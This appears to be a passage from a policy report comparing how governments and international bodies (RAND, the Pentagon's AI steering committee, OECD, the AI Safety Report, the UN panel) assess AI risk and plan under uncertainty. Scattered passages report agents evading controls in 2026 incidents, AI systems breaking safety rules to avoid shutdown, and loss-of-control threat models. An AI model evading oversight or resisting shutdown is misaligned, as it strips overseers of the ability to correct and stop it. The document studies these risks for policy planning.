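The assessment describes two dangers from AI. AI could make existing catastrophes worse, including pandemics and nuclear war. It could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or disempower humanity, leaving people unable to determine their own future. These dangers overlap with the other hazards in the table. If someone used AI to design a deadly virus, the outbreak would belong under both AI and pandemics, so adding up the six risks would count it twice.

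Willis and colleagues thought that the risks from asteroids and volcanoes would stay the same or fall over the next decade, while the other risks appeared to be rising. They could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI was rising. British emergency planners have to choose one likelihood score for every entry in their register, but RAND's researchers could leave the question open. Doing so was more honest, though it gives budget officials little help in dividing money between AI and pandemics.

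The assessment is most questionable in its treatment of recovery. For each hazard, it listed measures that governments could consider. Those for AI included human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring of systems in use, the ability to modify a system or return to an earlier version, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. But it marked response and recovery for AI as "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. For supervolcanoes, by contrast, it listed even untested ideas, such as tents in the stratosphere to contain the erupted material.

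This was a mistake even given the evidence available in 2024, because hospitals and power companies can prepare for many of the effects whatever the cause. The agent incidents of summer 2026 made the judgement even harder to defend.

The researchers recommended that governments develop plans where the evidence is adequate, fund research to reduce uncertainty, and adapt their planning where research can't resolve it. AI will probably remain in the last category for some time, and officials who wait for adequate evidence may not get it until the first catastrophe happens.

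It is unclear how much of the strategy and the exercise the government has carried out. RAND has continued to study the subject. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a separate Delphi survey of 24 American experts on which legal and policy measures would do most to prevent AI catastrophes. This is a more practical question, because people who disagree about whether the danger is 1% or 20% may still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most.

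In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until safeguards are in place, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A pause was the most drastic measure on RAND's 2024 list, but the list probably had little to do with the bill, because many people had already called for a pause. Trump has dismissed concerns like those behind the bill and argues that restrictions would help China.

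### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The armed forces will use advanced AI and may also have to face it in enemy hands. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act, requires the Secretary of Defense to establish a committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It ceases to exist at the end of 2027.

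The law gives seats to thirteen senior officials. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, are co-chairs. The others include the deputy heads of the armed services, the under secretaries in charge of research, intelligence, finance and weapons buying, and the department's chief AI officer. The secretary can add members, but the law does not guarantee a seat to the under secretary for policy, who helps to approve autonomous weapons, or to any independent expert on AI safety.

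The committee's main job is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. To do this, it must forecast how the technology will develop over several planning horizons. For example, it must consider new kinds of models and chips, and the power and buildings that future systems will need. It must also study what America's adversaries are doing and find ways to defend against it.

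The committee must also assess how AI could affect commanders' oversight and whether people could override AI systems. This could be the most valuable part of its work. An officer may have the formal right to reject a system's choice of target but only four seconds to do so. Before the department buys a system, the assessment could show where that is likely to happen.

### AGI without a definition

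An earlier bill, *S. 2604* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July, would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". It defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". The final law uses a broader name and does not define AGI.

Commentators have supplied their own definitions of AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed people at any task. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, described AGI as AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking. A system that does the work of most accountants and lawyers but can't invent a new branch of mathematics might count as AGI for Kraus and not for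 IBM. Members of the steering committee could disagree in the same way without noticing it.

Leaving AGI undefined does less harm than it might, because the committee has to plan for anything more advanced than existing systems, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. That threshold rises as the technology improves, so a policy written for systems more advanced than those of December 2025 may already cover some that companies sell today.

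Before the bill became law, Congress also added a duty to write a policy on risk mitigation, a requirement for quarterly meetings and a study of human override. It dropped a passage about loans and purchase commitments to pay for AGI. The law is therefore somewhat more cautious than the bill, though under both, the department is expected to adopt the technology.

### Whether the committee has met

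Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material as of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline, to show that the department had established the committee or held a first meeting. The department may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce either event. That autumn, the department renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" but said that the mission would stay the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

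Basumallik and colleagues also worry that the committee may achieve little even if it meets. The law provides no dedicated staff or budget, and the members already have some of the busiest jobs in the department. The committee may hold only three or four meetings before its report is due. Its members might leave the work to junior staff, who could satisfy Congress with a report that avoids hard disagreements. However, similar committees have led the department to act on software and autonomous systems. The law also gives this committee eleven months after the report, which it could use to put its conclusions into practice if Congress keeps asking about them.

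On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, to request a staff briefing within 60 days. The letter appears in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Banks noted that nobody knows whether AI will soon match people at AI research, and he thought it wise to prepare for several possibilities. He asked, for instance, whether power use, cooling or chip shipments could reveal a secret Chinese data centre, and how officials would notice if China was close to AI that rapidly improves itself.

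All six areas that Banks suggested concern China, and none covers what the department should do if an American system escaped its operators' control. This omission became more obvious within months, when the rogue agents that worried governments turned out to belong to American companies.

### Where opportunity outweighs risk

RAND's assessment gives the most weight to danger because the 2022 law required it to cover only catastrophes. An official who read nothing else would learn that a pause in AI development might reduce the risk, but not what the country might give up, such as new medicines. *Global Trends* discusses benefits and harms together, but only in general terms and without identifying which decisions depend on them.

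The steering committee has to consider both risks and opportunities, but adoption comes first. Its strategy must cover how the department will adopt advanced AI, and the committee has no explicit duty to identify systems the department should refuse. Congress wants guardrails that keep appropriate decisions with people, but only "to the extent practical". The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the committee's work in one sentence that covers strategy, technology and resources but doesn't mention risk.

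The department's leaders favour speed more strongly. In their AI strategy, quoted by Kraus, they say that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks from AI that does not reliably do what people intend. In September 2026 the chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described a slowdown as unilateral disarmament. He said up to two million people a week used the department's AI platform, and only about 80,000 people in the department had used AI before the platform was introduced. The office that oversees the responsible use of AI has grown more slowly. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

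There is a serious argument for putting competition first, because falling behind is itself a long-term risk. If an adversary's AI can find a submarine or disable a power grid, American caution will not protect the crew or the grid. But a weapon that its commanders cannot reliably control is also a military weakness. A department that wants to win therefore has its own reasons to find out when an AI system will not follow orders, and little reason to leave that work to a three-person office.

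The timetable adds to the problem. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a separate team has until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing the AI models the department already uses. The steering committee is due to report on far more advanced systems four months earlier, so it will have to propose how to evaluate future AI before the department has agreed on how to evaluate the models it uses now.

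The department must publish the unclassified part of the committee's report, which will give outsiders their first good chance to judge the exercise. They could check whether the committee has defined AGI and named any test result that would make the department delay a system it wanted to use.

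## International assessments by the OECD, the UN and the AI Safety Report

The American studies served a government that employs thousands of analysts. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, according to the United Nations (UN) *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). These countries depend on assessments shared by many governments, which three international efforts now produce. The OECD has asked experts to score future benefits, risks and policies, and has described four ways AI could develop by 2030. The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence. The UN has surveyed experts and set up a scientific panel that reports to all UN member states.

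### How the OECD chose its priorities

In July 2023 the OECD announced an Expert Group on AI Futures, which had more than 65 members a year later. Its co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), the group was to advise governments on possible milestones in advanced AI, the technology's medium- and long-term benefits and risks, and policies that could shape them.

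OECD staff collected 131 candidate items from research, earlier meetings and members' suggestions: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions. Starting in August 2023, members scored each item from 0 to 10 on importance and on actionability (OECD, 2024). "Importance" meant how much governments should focus on the item, given the size and probability of its effects. "Actionability" meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve over perhaps 10 to 20 years if they had the political will.

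The OECD used the two scores to sort the items into four groups. Items that scored high on both were "policy opportunities", and important items that governments would find hard to influence needed "heightened attention". The OECD also calculated the variance of the scores, which shows how far the experts disagreed. For example, an item that ten experts all score 7 has the same average as an item that five score 10 and five score 4, but the variance is zero for the first and 9 for the second.

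The importance score combines likelihood and impact in one number, a weakness it shares with Canada's ranking. Some members also thought that people favour what they already know. They suspected this was why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits, since AI safety is easier to grasp than a benefit nobody has seen yet.

The way the staff used early results to sketch desirable and undesirable futures was more questionable. They took the top fifth of items by importance, then kept only those in the top half of the actionability scale. This filter removes grave dangers that governments can't yet do much about, even though such dangers are a good reason to fund research. Members asked the OECD to make clear that low actionability did not mean low priority.

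By June 2024 the list had shrunk slightly, to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policies. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), published that November, presents ten of each. The table follows the summary in the OECD's *AI's potential futures*, which numbers the items but does not describe them as ranked. Items in the same row are not connected.

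| Benefits | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | More sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Limits or bans on harmful uses |
| Less poverty and inequality | Races that put speed before safety | Disclosure of how developers build and test AI |
| Help with climate change and other global problems | AI objectives that don't match human intentions | Risk management throughout a system's life |
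| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Cooperation to reduce racing |
| Better production and sharing of information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Investment in safety research |
| Better health care and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparing workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | Empowering civil society |
| Empowered citizens and civil society | Opaque systems and unclear accountability | Preventing concentration of power |
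| More transparent institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

AI could widen or narrow inequality, depending on who shares in the gains. Estimates of those gains vary too widely for a finance ministry to plan around. The OECD cites figures ranging from a 1–7% rise in world output by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades if someone builds AGI.

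The list of ten risks is also cautious for a group meant to look far ahead. The OECD describes all of them as present today, and most were already familiar in 2024. Broad headings like these are easy for 65 people to accept. The ten policies are more useful, because a minister can check which ones their country has adopted.

### What the OECD's experts could not agree on

The group disagreed most about AGI. At a meeting in June 2024, several members wanted a separate stream of work on it and asked what governments would do if it arrived by 2027. Others doubted that the concept was coherent. According to the OECD (2024), one member said that big technology companies often drove talk of AGI to help raise money, and that narrower systems could still cause tremendous problems. Another wanted to start from the risks with the best evidence. That would lead a foresight group back to harms that have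 already occurred, though it is a sensible approach for a regulator.

Members also disagreed about whether nuclear weapons treaties were a good model for AI, and whether to put broad governance questions ahead of technical safety. One thought existing data protection law might be the best remedy for some harms, while another wanted governments to build the capacity to regulate AI specifically.

The top ten has no separate entry for loss of control. The closest is AI whose objectives don't match human intentions, which the OECD says could have catastrophic consequences. In November 2024, the month the list came out, most participants at the group's next meeting hesitated to make loss of control a near-term priority, according to *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, an account on the website of the research firm Emerj. In June, Rossi had already suggested the better approach of setting out both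 sides of the debate so that policymakers could follow it.

### Four paths to 2030

The OECD's next major publication, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), examined how AI itself might advance. It combined published research, interviews with nine experts, foresight methods and projections of past trends, using evidence available up to October 2025. The Expert Group reviewed the results.

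They rated AI on nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 means roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The table shows 2030 scores for two of these abilities, along with the length of task, in human working time, that AI would complete at least half the time.

| In mid-2030 | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
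|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software task | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Task with a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
| What people still do | Give detailed prompts and check the work | Define tasks and review important decisions | Set general aims and limits | Collaborate where necessary |

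The task lengths come from simple assumptions. In the first path, AI stops at double its 2025 level. In the second, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. The third keeps the current rate, and in the fourth each doubling comes 10% faster. The "days" appear to be 24 hours long. If a two-hour task length doubles every seven months for 57 months, it reaches about 560 hours, which is 24 full days or 14 weeks of full-time work. A reader who assumed eight-hour days would underestimate the third path by a factor of three.

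Hobbs and colleagues give evidence for and against each path. Progress could stall because larger models may be bringing smaller gains than developers expected, and training in step-by-step reasoning may not help much outside mathematics and programming. But researchers keep finding more efficient methods. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, and it would be surprising if such improvements ended.

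One reason to expect continued progress is that developers could probably keep increasing computing power at recent rates until 2030. They could then train a model with 10,000 times as much computing power as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Electricity may become the limit around that time. The investment would also have to keep paying off, which is not guaranteed.

Acceleration depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research. Trials with programmers have produced conflicting results. In one set, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks in the same time. In another trial, experienced developers were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Companies have since replaced the tools tested, so these trials are weak evidence of what AI will contribute in 2028.

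The OECD assigns no probabilities to the four paths. But when Hobbs and colleagues asked their experts what they expected in 2030, the answers matched the two middle paths, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. All the experts thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, and some included superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, in that range. A planner could reasonably give the two middle paths the most weight, but nine interviews are too few to justify ignoring the outer two.

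Hobbs and colleagues give robots more attention than the other international assessments do. Progress in physical tasks has been slower because good training data are scarce and robots cope badly with unfamiliar surroundings. Even in the "Progress Accelerates" scenario, robots stay below human level. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants in which some abilities advance faster than others. In "Simple Robots", machines learn to handle changing light, weather and clutter although overall AI progress has slowed. In "Digital-Only AI", software keeps improving but robots barely improve. The British scenarios for 2030 don't allow for either of these possibilities.

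A ministry planning for care robots would find little help in these international assessments. None of the OECD's thirty priorities is about robots. The AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, which mostly runs on ordinary computers. The United Nations panel's executive summary lists interaction with physical systems among AI's remaining weaknesses and mentions automated chemistry laboratories, but it does not discuss robots in homes or hospitals.

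### How the International AI Safety Report is made

In November 2023, governments at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared review of the science. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, to lead it. An interim edition came out in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the UK government.

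Independent researchers write the AI Safety Report. About 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominate someone to an advisory panel. Panel members comment on drafts, as do outside reviewers from companies, universities and civil society. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The report summarises existing research and doesn't recommend policies.

The nominees have no veto, and Bengio and the writers have the final say on the content. No government or contributor has to agree with all of it. The process is looser than the one for the UN's climate reports, whose summaries governments approve line by line. When a question is disputed, the writers describe the competing views and the evidence for each rather than vote, so a minority position can stay in the text.

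### Progress and loss of control in the 2026 edition

The February 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report drew on the OECD's four paths for its outlook to 2030, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if recent trends held, AI could by 2030 complete software tasks that take people several days. They put the length of tasks AI could already complete reliably at half an hour. METR's figure for the same month was 12 hours, but it required only a 50% success rate, while theirs required 80%.

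The AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not enough to make it possible. A system would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. Experts disagreed widely about how likely this was, with some finding it implausible and others taking seriously outcomes as severe as human extinction. The report said that governments might need to prepare well in advance despite the uncertainty.

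The agent incidents of the following summer fit this assessment fairly well. Agents evaded some controls and carried out plans over several days, but their operators stopped them.

### The UN's survey and its scientific panel

In August 2024 a UN advisory body on AI surveyed about 350 experts in 68 countries for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. About seven in ten were concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. When asked about 14 kinds of risk, 78% were concerned about damage to the integrity of information, 75% about the use of AI by states in armed conflict, and 74% about inequality, including the concentration of wealth and power.

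These percentages measure how many experts share a worry, not how bad the harm would be. A danger that a third of them considered catastrophic and the rest dismissed would rank near the bottom. The 18-month forecast ended in February 2026 and has proved reasonably accurate. By that summer there was evidence of deaths linked to chatbots that reinforced users' beliefs, and of criminals using AI in cyberattacks. But nobody had defined "substantially", so a sceptic could still dispute the result.

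The advisory body also proposed a permanent scientific panel, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). They serve as individuals and don't represent their governments. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

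The panel's job is to document where scientists agree and disagree, without telling governments what to do. Its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so it can't properly examine AI in armed conflict, which was among the top concerns in the UN's survey.

The panel's first product, the preliminary report of July 2026, went to governments in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel found that AI already brings large benefits. The AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. The panel also found that access was very uneven. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%.

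The panel wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It found growing evidence that agents already violate instructions, including laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety rules to avoid being shut down. It added that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

### What each method offers a government

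The OECD's scoring forced experts to choose, which makes it the easiest of the three to turn into a work plan. But the scores don't come with reasons, so an official who disagrees with the result can't tell which fact or argument would have changed it.

A review of evidence supplies those reasons. An official can see which claims rest on experiments and which on expert opinion, and can update one claim without redoing the rest. But the Safety Report doesn't say whether to spend the next million on cyber defence or on research into loss of control. Participants at the OECD group's November 2024 meeting heard a call to keep scientific reports separate from policy reports (OECD, 2025). Separating them protects the science from political bargaining, but someone still has to set the priorities.

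The UN panel also reviews evidence, and its mandate allows every member state to question its findings, including countries that were not invited to the Bletchley Park summit. This matters most for governments that use AI they cannot build or inspect. The mandate does not oblige any government to act, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, opposed the panel's appointments.

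Agreement among the three bodies is weaker evidence than agreement among independent bodies would be, because they share people and sources. Bengio leads the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed. The Safety Report's writers helped with the OECD's paths to 2030, which then informed the Safety Report. The UN panel also describes the same "evidence dilemma" as the Safety Report.

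### Whether consensus blunts warnings

A common complaint about international reports is that the need for consensus makes them bland. The OECD's top ten supports this complaint, since neither AGI nor loss of control has its own place on the list, even though members argued about both at length.

The UN panel is harder to criticize because its members, who include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, still warned of catastrophe and said that control methods were lacking. They could do so partly because they needed only broad agreement and did not each have to endorse every point. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says the report's real value is how quickly experts from different countries agreed.

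The panel's warnings include no probabilities or dates, and "may lead to" could mean anything from a remote chance to a near certainty. The panel's mandate also kept it from recommending a response, but at the launch UN secretary-general António Guterres told governments "do not wait", UN News (2026) reported.

In 2024, Rossi proposed another way around the problem at the OECD. The group would keep formal publications for subjects on which members agreed, and use working papers and blog posts for more exploratory ideas. The OECD published the four paths to 2030 as a working paper that does not represent its official views, and the paper discusses both AGI and superintelligence. However, a government can more easily ignore a paper that its own delegates never had to approve.

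### Whether yearly reports age too fast

The OECD's ranking was the slowest of these products, as the report appeared 15 months after members began scoring in August 2023. Some members suggested repeating the survey to see how opinions had changed, and the OECD said it would consider this.

The OECD published its paths to 2030 only four months after its last evidence, but part of the work was already out of date. One path, Progress Stalls, assumed that AI would level off at software tasks of about four hours. In the month the paper appeared, METR's estimate for the best system was 12 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but that explains only part of the threefold difference. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD described.

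Bengio's team finished writing the first full edition of the AI Safety Report in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note saying that the risks might need reassessment. In October and November 2025, the team published two shorter updates between editions, one on AI's abilities and one on safeguards. The UN panel also plans revisions during the year and briefs on single subjects.

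These updates work well for measurements, which change within months. They matter less for findings such as the concentration of computing power, which a yearly report can cover well enough. The harder problem is that governments meet on a fixed schedule. The next Global Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first. The panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, AI will be able to complete tasks about three to six times as long at the second meeting as at the first.

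## Deciding when probabilities are unknown

Officials have to make some decisions about AI before the next international report comes out. A ministry has to renew a contract, set a budget or respond to a bill by a certain date, and doing nothing is one of its choices. Under deep uncertainty it has no reliable probabilities, but it can still compare plans, identify the assumptions behind each and avoid the choices that are hardest to undo.

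### The evidence dilemma and its older form

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on limited evidence and waiting until it may be too late. According to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave a government that waited with no effective response.

At the time, companies and governments were working on two ways to ease the dilemma. The first triggers specific safety measures when new evidence of danger appears. The second requires a developer to provide evidence that a new model is safe before releasing it. When nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, the developer can release it under the first approach but not under the second.

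David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described an older form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they see the effects, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system order its medicines. In the first year, the hospital could return the job to its pharmacists within a week. Eight years later, the hospital no longer trusts the system, but those pharmacists have left and the suppliers accept only automatic orders, so the hospital would have to rebuild a department to replace it.

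Collingridge worried about the difficulty of change as much as the lack of evidence, so better forecasts would solve only part of his problem. He recommended decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong. For example, the hospital could keep two pharmacists in practice and one supplier it can still reach. This advice is less useful for a model that a developer has released for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

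*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, addresses some risks now and defers others until more is known about the abilities that would cause them. The researchers expect to foresee the deferred risks in time as long as safety research speeds up along with AI development. This may be optimistic, since AI broke into AISI's Zero Energy network much sooner than AISI expected.

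### Three plans and three futures

In this invented example, a government is deciding how much to invest in safeguards against advanced AI, such as engineers who can contain escaped agents and hospitals that can work without their computers. It can wait, invest in stages or invest in full now. Its analysts consider three futures and give each option a payoff in each future, in points meant to combine money, lives and anything else the government cares about.

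| Payoff | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Staged investment | 8 | 7 | −5 |
| Full investment | 3 | 5 | 0 |

Waiting is the best choice if progress is slow, because the country will hardly need the safeguards, but it is disastrous in a take-off, when AI rapidly improves itself.

The usual way to choose is by expected value. The analysts multiply each payoff by the probability of the future in which it occurs, then add up the results. The sums below use three sets of probabilities, each listed in the order slow, continued, take-off.

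| Probabilities | Waiting | Staged investment | Full investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 9 + 0.36 − 0.2 = **9.16** | 7.2 + 0.63 − 0.05 = 7.78 | 2.7 + 0.45 + 0 = 3.15 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 6 + 1.2 − 2 = 5.2 | 4.8 + 2.1 − 0.5 = **6.4** | 1.8 + 1.5 + 0 = 3.3 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 3 + 0.8 − 10 = −6.2 | 2.4 + 1.4 − 2.5 = 1.3 | 0.9 + 1 + 0 = **1.9** |

Each option has the highest expected value in one of the three rows, and well-informed people could defend the probabilities in any of them. The ranking also depends on the payoffs. If waiting scored −200 in a take-off instead of −20, its expected value in the first row would fall to 7.36, and staging would rank first even with a 1% chance of a take-off.

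The government may not need to settle the probabilities, though. Subtracting one row of payoffs from another shows that staging beats waiting whenever

3 × P(continued) + 15 × P(take-off) > 2 × P(slow)

where P is the probability of each future. If everyone accepts a 10% chance of a take-off, staging is the best of the three options unless the chance of slow progress is above 84%. An adviser who puts slow progress at 20% and one who puts it at 80% can therefore agree on the decision while disagreeing about the future.

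Some experts do estimate probabilities. In a Delphi survey by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), they gave 18 of these risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continue, but gave only five that chance if people take reasonable, cost-effective measures.

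A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. These thresholds describe very different events, since a single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The experts also specialise in AI risk, so they may worry about it more than their colleagues. The researchers warned against combining the probabilities into one total, because the categories overlap. The fall from 18 risks to five is probably the most useful result for a minister, because it estimates what action would achieve.

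### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret is a decision rule that needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that future. For example, if progress is slow, waiting gives 10 and staging gives 8, so staging has a regret of 2.

| Regret | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest |
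|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 10 − 10 = 0 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 0 − (−20) = 20 | 20 |
| Staged investment | 10 − 8 = 2 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 0 − (−5) = 5 | **5** |
| Full investment | 10 − 3 = 7 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 7 |

Staging wins because it is never more than 5 points worse than the best choice. But small changes to the table can change the result. If staging scored −8 in a take-off, its largest regret would be 8, and full investment would win with a largest regret of 7. Full investment would also win if the analysts added a fourth future, an early take-off that arrives before the second stage is ready, with payoffs of −20, −12 and −2, because staging's regret there would be 10.

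Adding an option that nobody wants can change which option wins. Suppose an official proposes an emergency programme that takes over most of the country's engineers, with payoffs of −10, −5 and 10. Its largest regret is 20, so it loses. But it raises the best payoff in a take-off from 0 to 10, which raises the largest regret to 15 for staging and 10 for full investment, so full investment now wins. An official who prefers full investment could therefore get it chosen by proposing a more extreme option.

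Minimax regret also gives a take-off the same weight whether its chance is one in two or one in a million. Somebody still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to go in the table, which is itself a judgement about likelihood. Other rules that avoid estimating probabilities can give different answers. A government that looked only at each option's worst payoff would choose full investment, whose worst payoff is 0. One that treated the three futures as equally likely would choose staging, which averages 3.3 points, against 2.7 for full investment and −2 for waiting.

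### Robust decision making

When a comparison covers only three futures, somebody can choose them to favor a particular plan, or leave out an important case by accident. Robust decision making uses far more futures. As RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* explains, analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times to see how a plan performs across a range of plausible futures. They look for a plan that does well enough in most of them compared with the alternatives, even if it is not the best in any one. RAND has used the method to help a water agency plan for climate change, and to study whether federal terrorism insurance would cost or save taxpayers money.

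For the invented government, it would work like this:

1. Officials and analysts agree on the goals, list the available plans and the things nobody can predict, and build a model that connects them. The uncertain factors might include how fast AI improves, how often agents escape and how long it takes to train an engineer.
2. The analysts run every plan through thousands of combinations of those factors.
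3. They search the results for conditions that separate success from failure. They might find that staging fails mainly when AI's abilities double in under four months and training takes over two years.
4. Officials compare what each plan gains and gives up under those conditions, and consider whether the conditions are plausible enough to plan for.
5. They change the plan to cover the weakness, perhaps by training the engineers first and buying equipment later, and run the tests again.

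Officials return to likelihood in the fourth step, but by then they have one narrow question to debate rather than a probability to estimate for every possible future. The method is a more ambitious stress test than the British scenarios allow, because analysts search for the futures in which the plan fails instead of choosing futures beforehand.

In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) applied the method to automation policy, modelling 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of futures. The futures varied in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far different tasks depend on one another. Sytsma separated "horizontal" automation, in which machines take over people's work (such as a robot replacing a night carer), from "vertical" automation, which improves processes that machines already carry out (such as a faster robot in an automated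 warehouse).

All the best packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. Whether governments should also encourage horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself. A finance ministry could therefore start with the vertical incentives and watch those two factors before deciding on horizontal ones. Sytsma also found that very fast growth required increasingly specific technological conditions and policy choices, so a government that aims for it has to accept a less robust plan.

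Sytsma measured robustness as the chance of reaching a goal across the simulated futures. That figure depends on which futures the analyst simulates. If automation spreads quickly in half of them, the analyst has in effect given fast automation a weight of one half. He also judged policies by income and inequality, so a policy package could look robust and still increase the danger from systems that nobody can control.

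*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using these tools more widely in AI governance. It argues that preparing in detail for the one to three likeliest scenarios is often futile, and that planners would do better to generate thousands of scenarios and find policies that work in almost all of them. This is sensible for jobs or tax receipts, where economists have models to start from. But nobody has a tested model of how loss of control would happen, and running a wrong model a thousand times would only make its answer look more reliable.

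### Plans that change at set triggers

Staged investment helps only if the government knows when to start the next stage. In an adaptive plan, officials decide at the start what to do immediately, which signs to watch, what level of each sign will trigger further action, and what that action will be.

The trigger has to allow for the time it takes to act. In another invented example, escaped agents become very hard to contain once AI can complete hacking tasks that take a person 100 hours, and the second stage of safeguards takes 18 months to build. If the task length doubles every 4.7 months, one of the rates AISI has measured, it grows about 14-fold in 18 months, so the trigger should be set at tasks of about 7 hours. Officials who assumed a doubling every eight months would set it at 21 hours. If the faster rate then held, AI would reach 100 hours less than 11 months after the trigger,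 and the safeguards would arrive more than seven months late.

On the day AI passed 7 hours, most people would probably think it too soon to spend the money. This is the main reason to agree on the trigger in advance, preferably with the funds already set aside.

Triggers can also become outdated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from three academic and policy leaders, recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measure behind a threshold as well as change its level. METR's difficulty measuring systems that complete nearly all its tasks shows why a measure may need replacing. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise favours review processes tied to risk and capability thresholds, with documentation and reporting duties, over a single exhaustive law.

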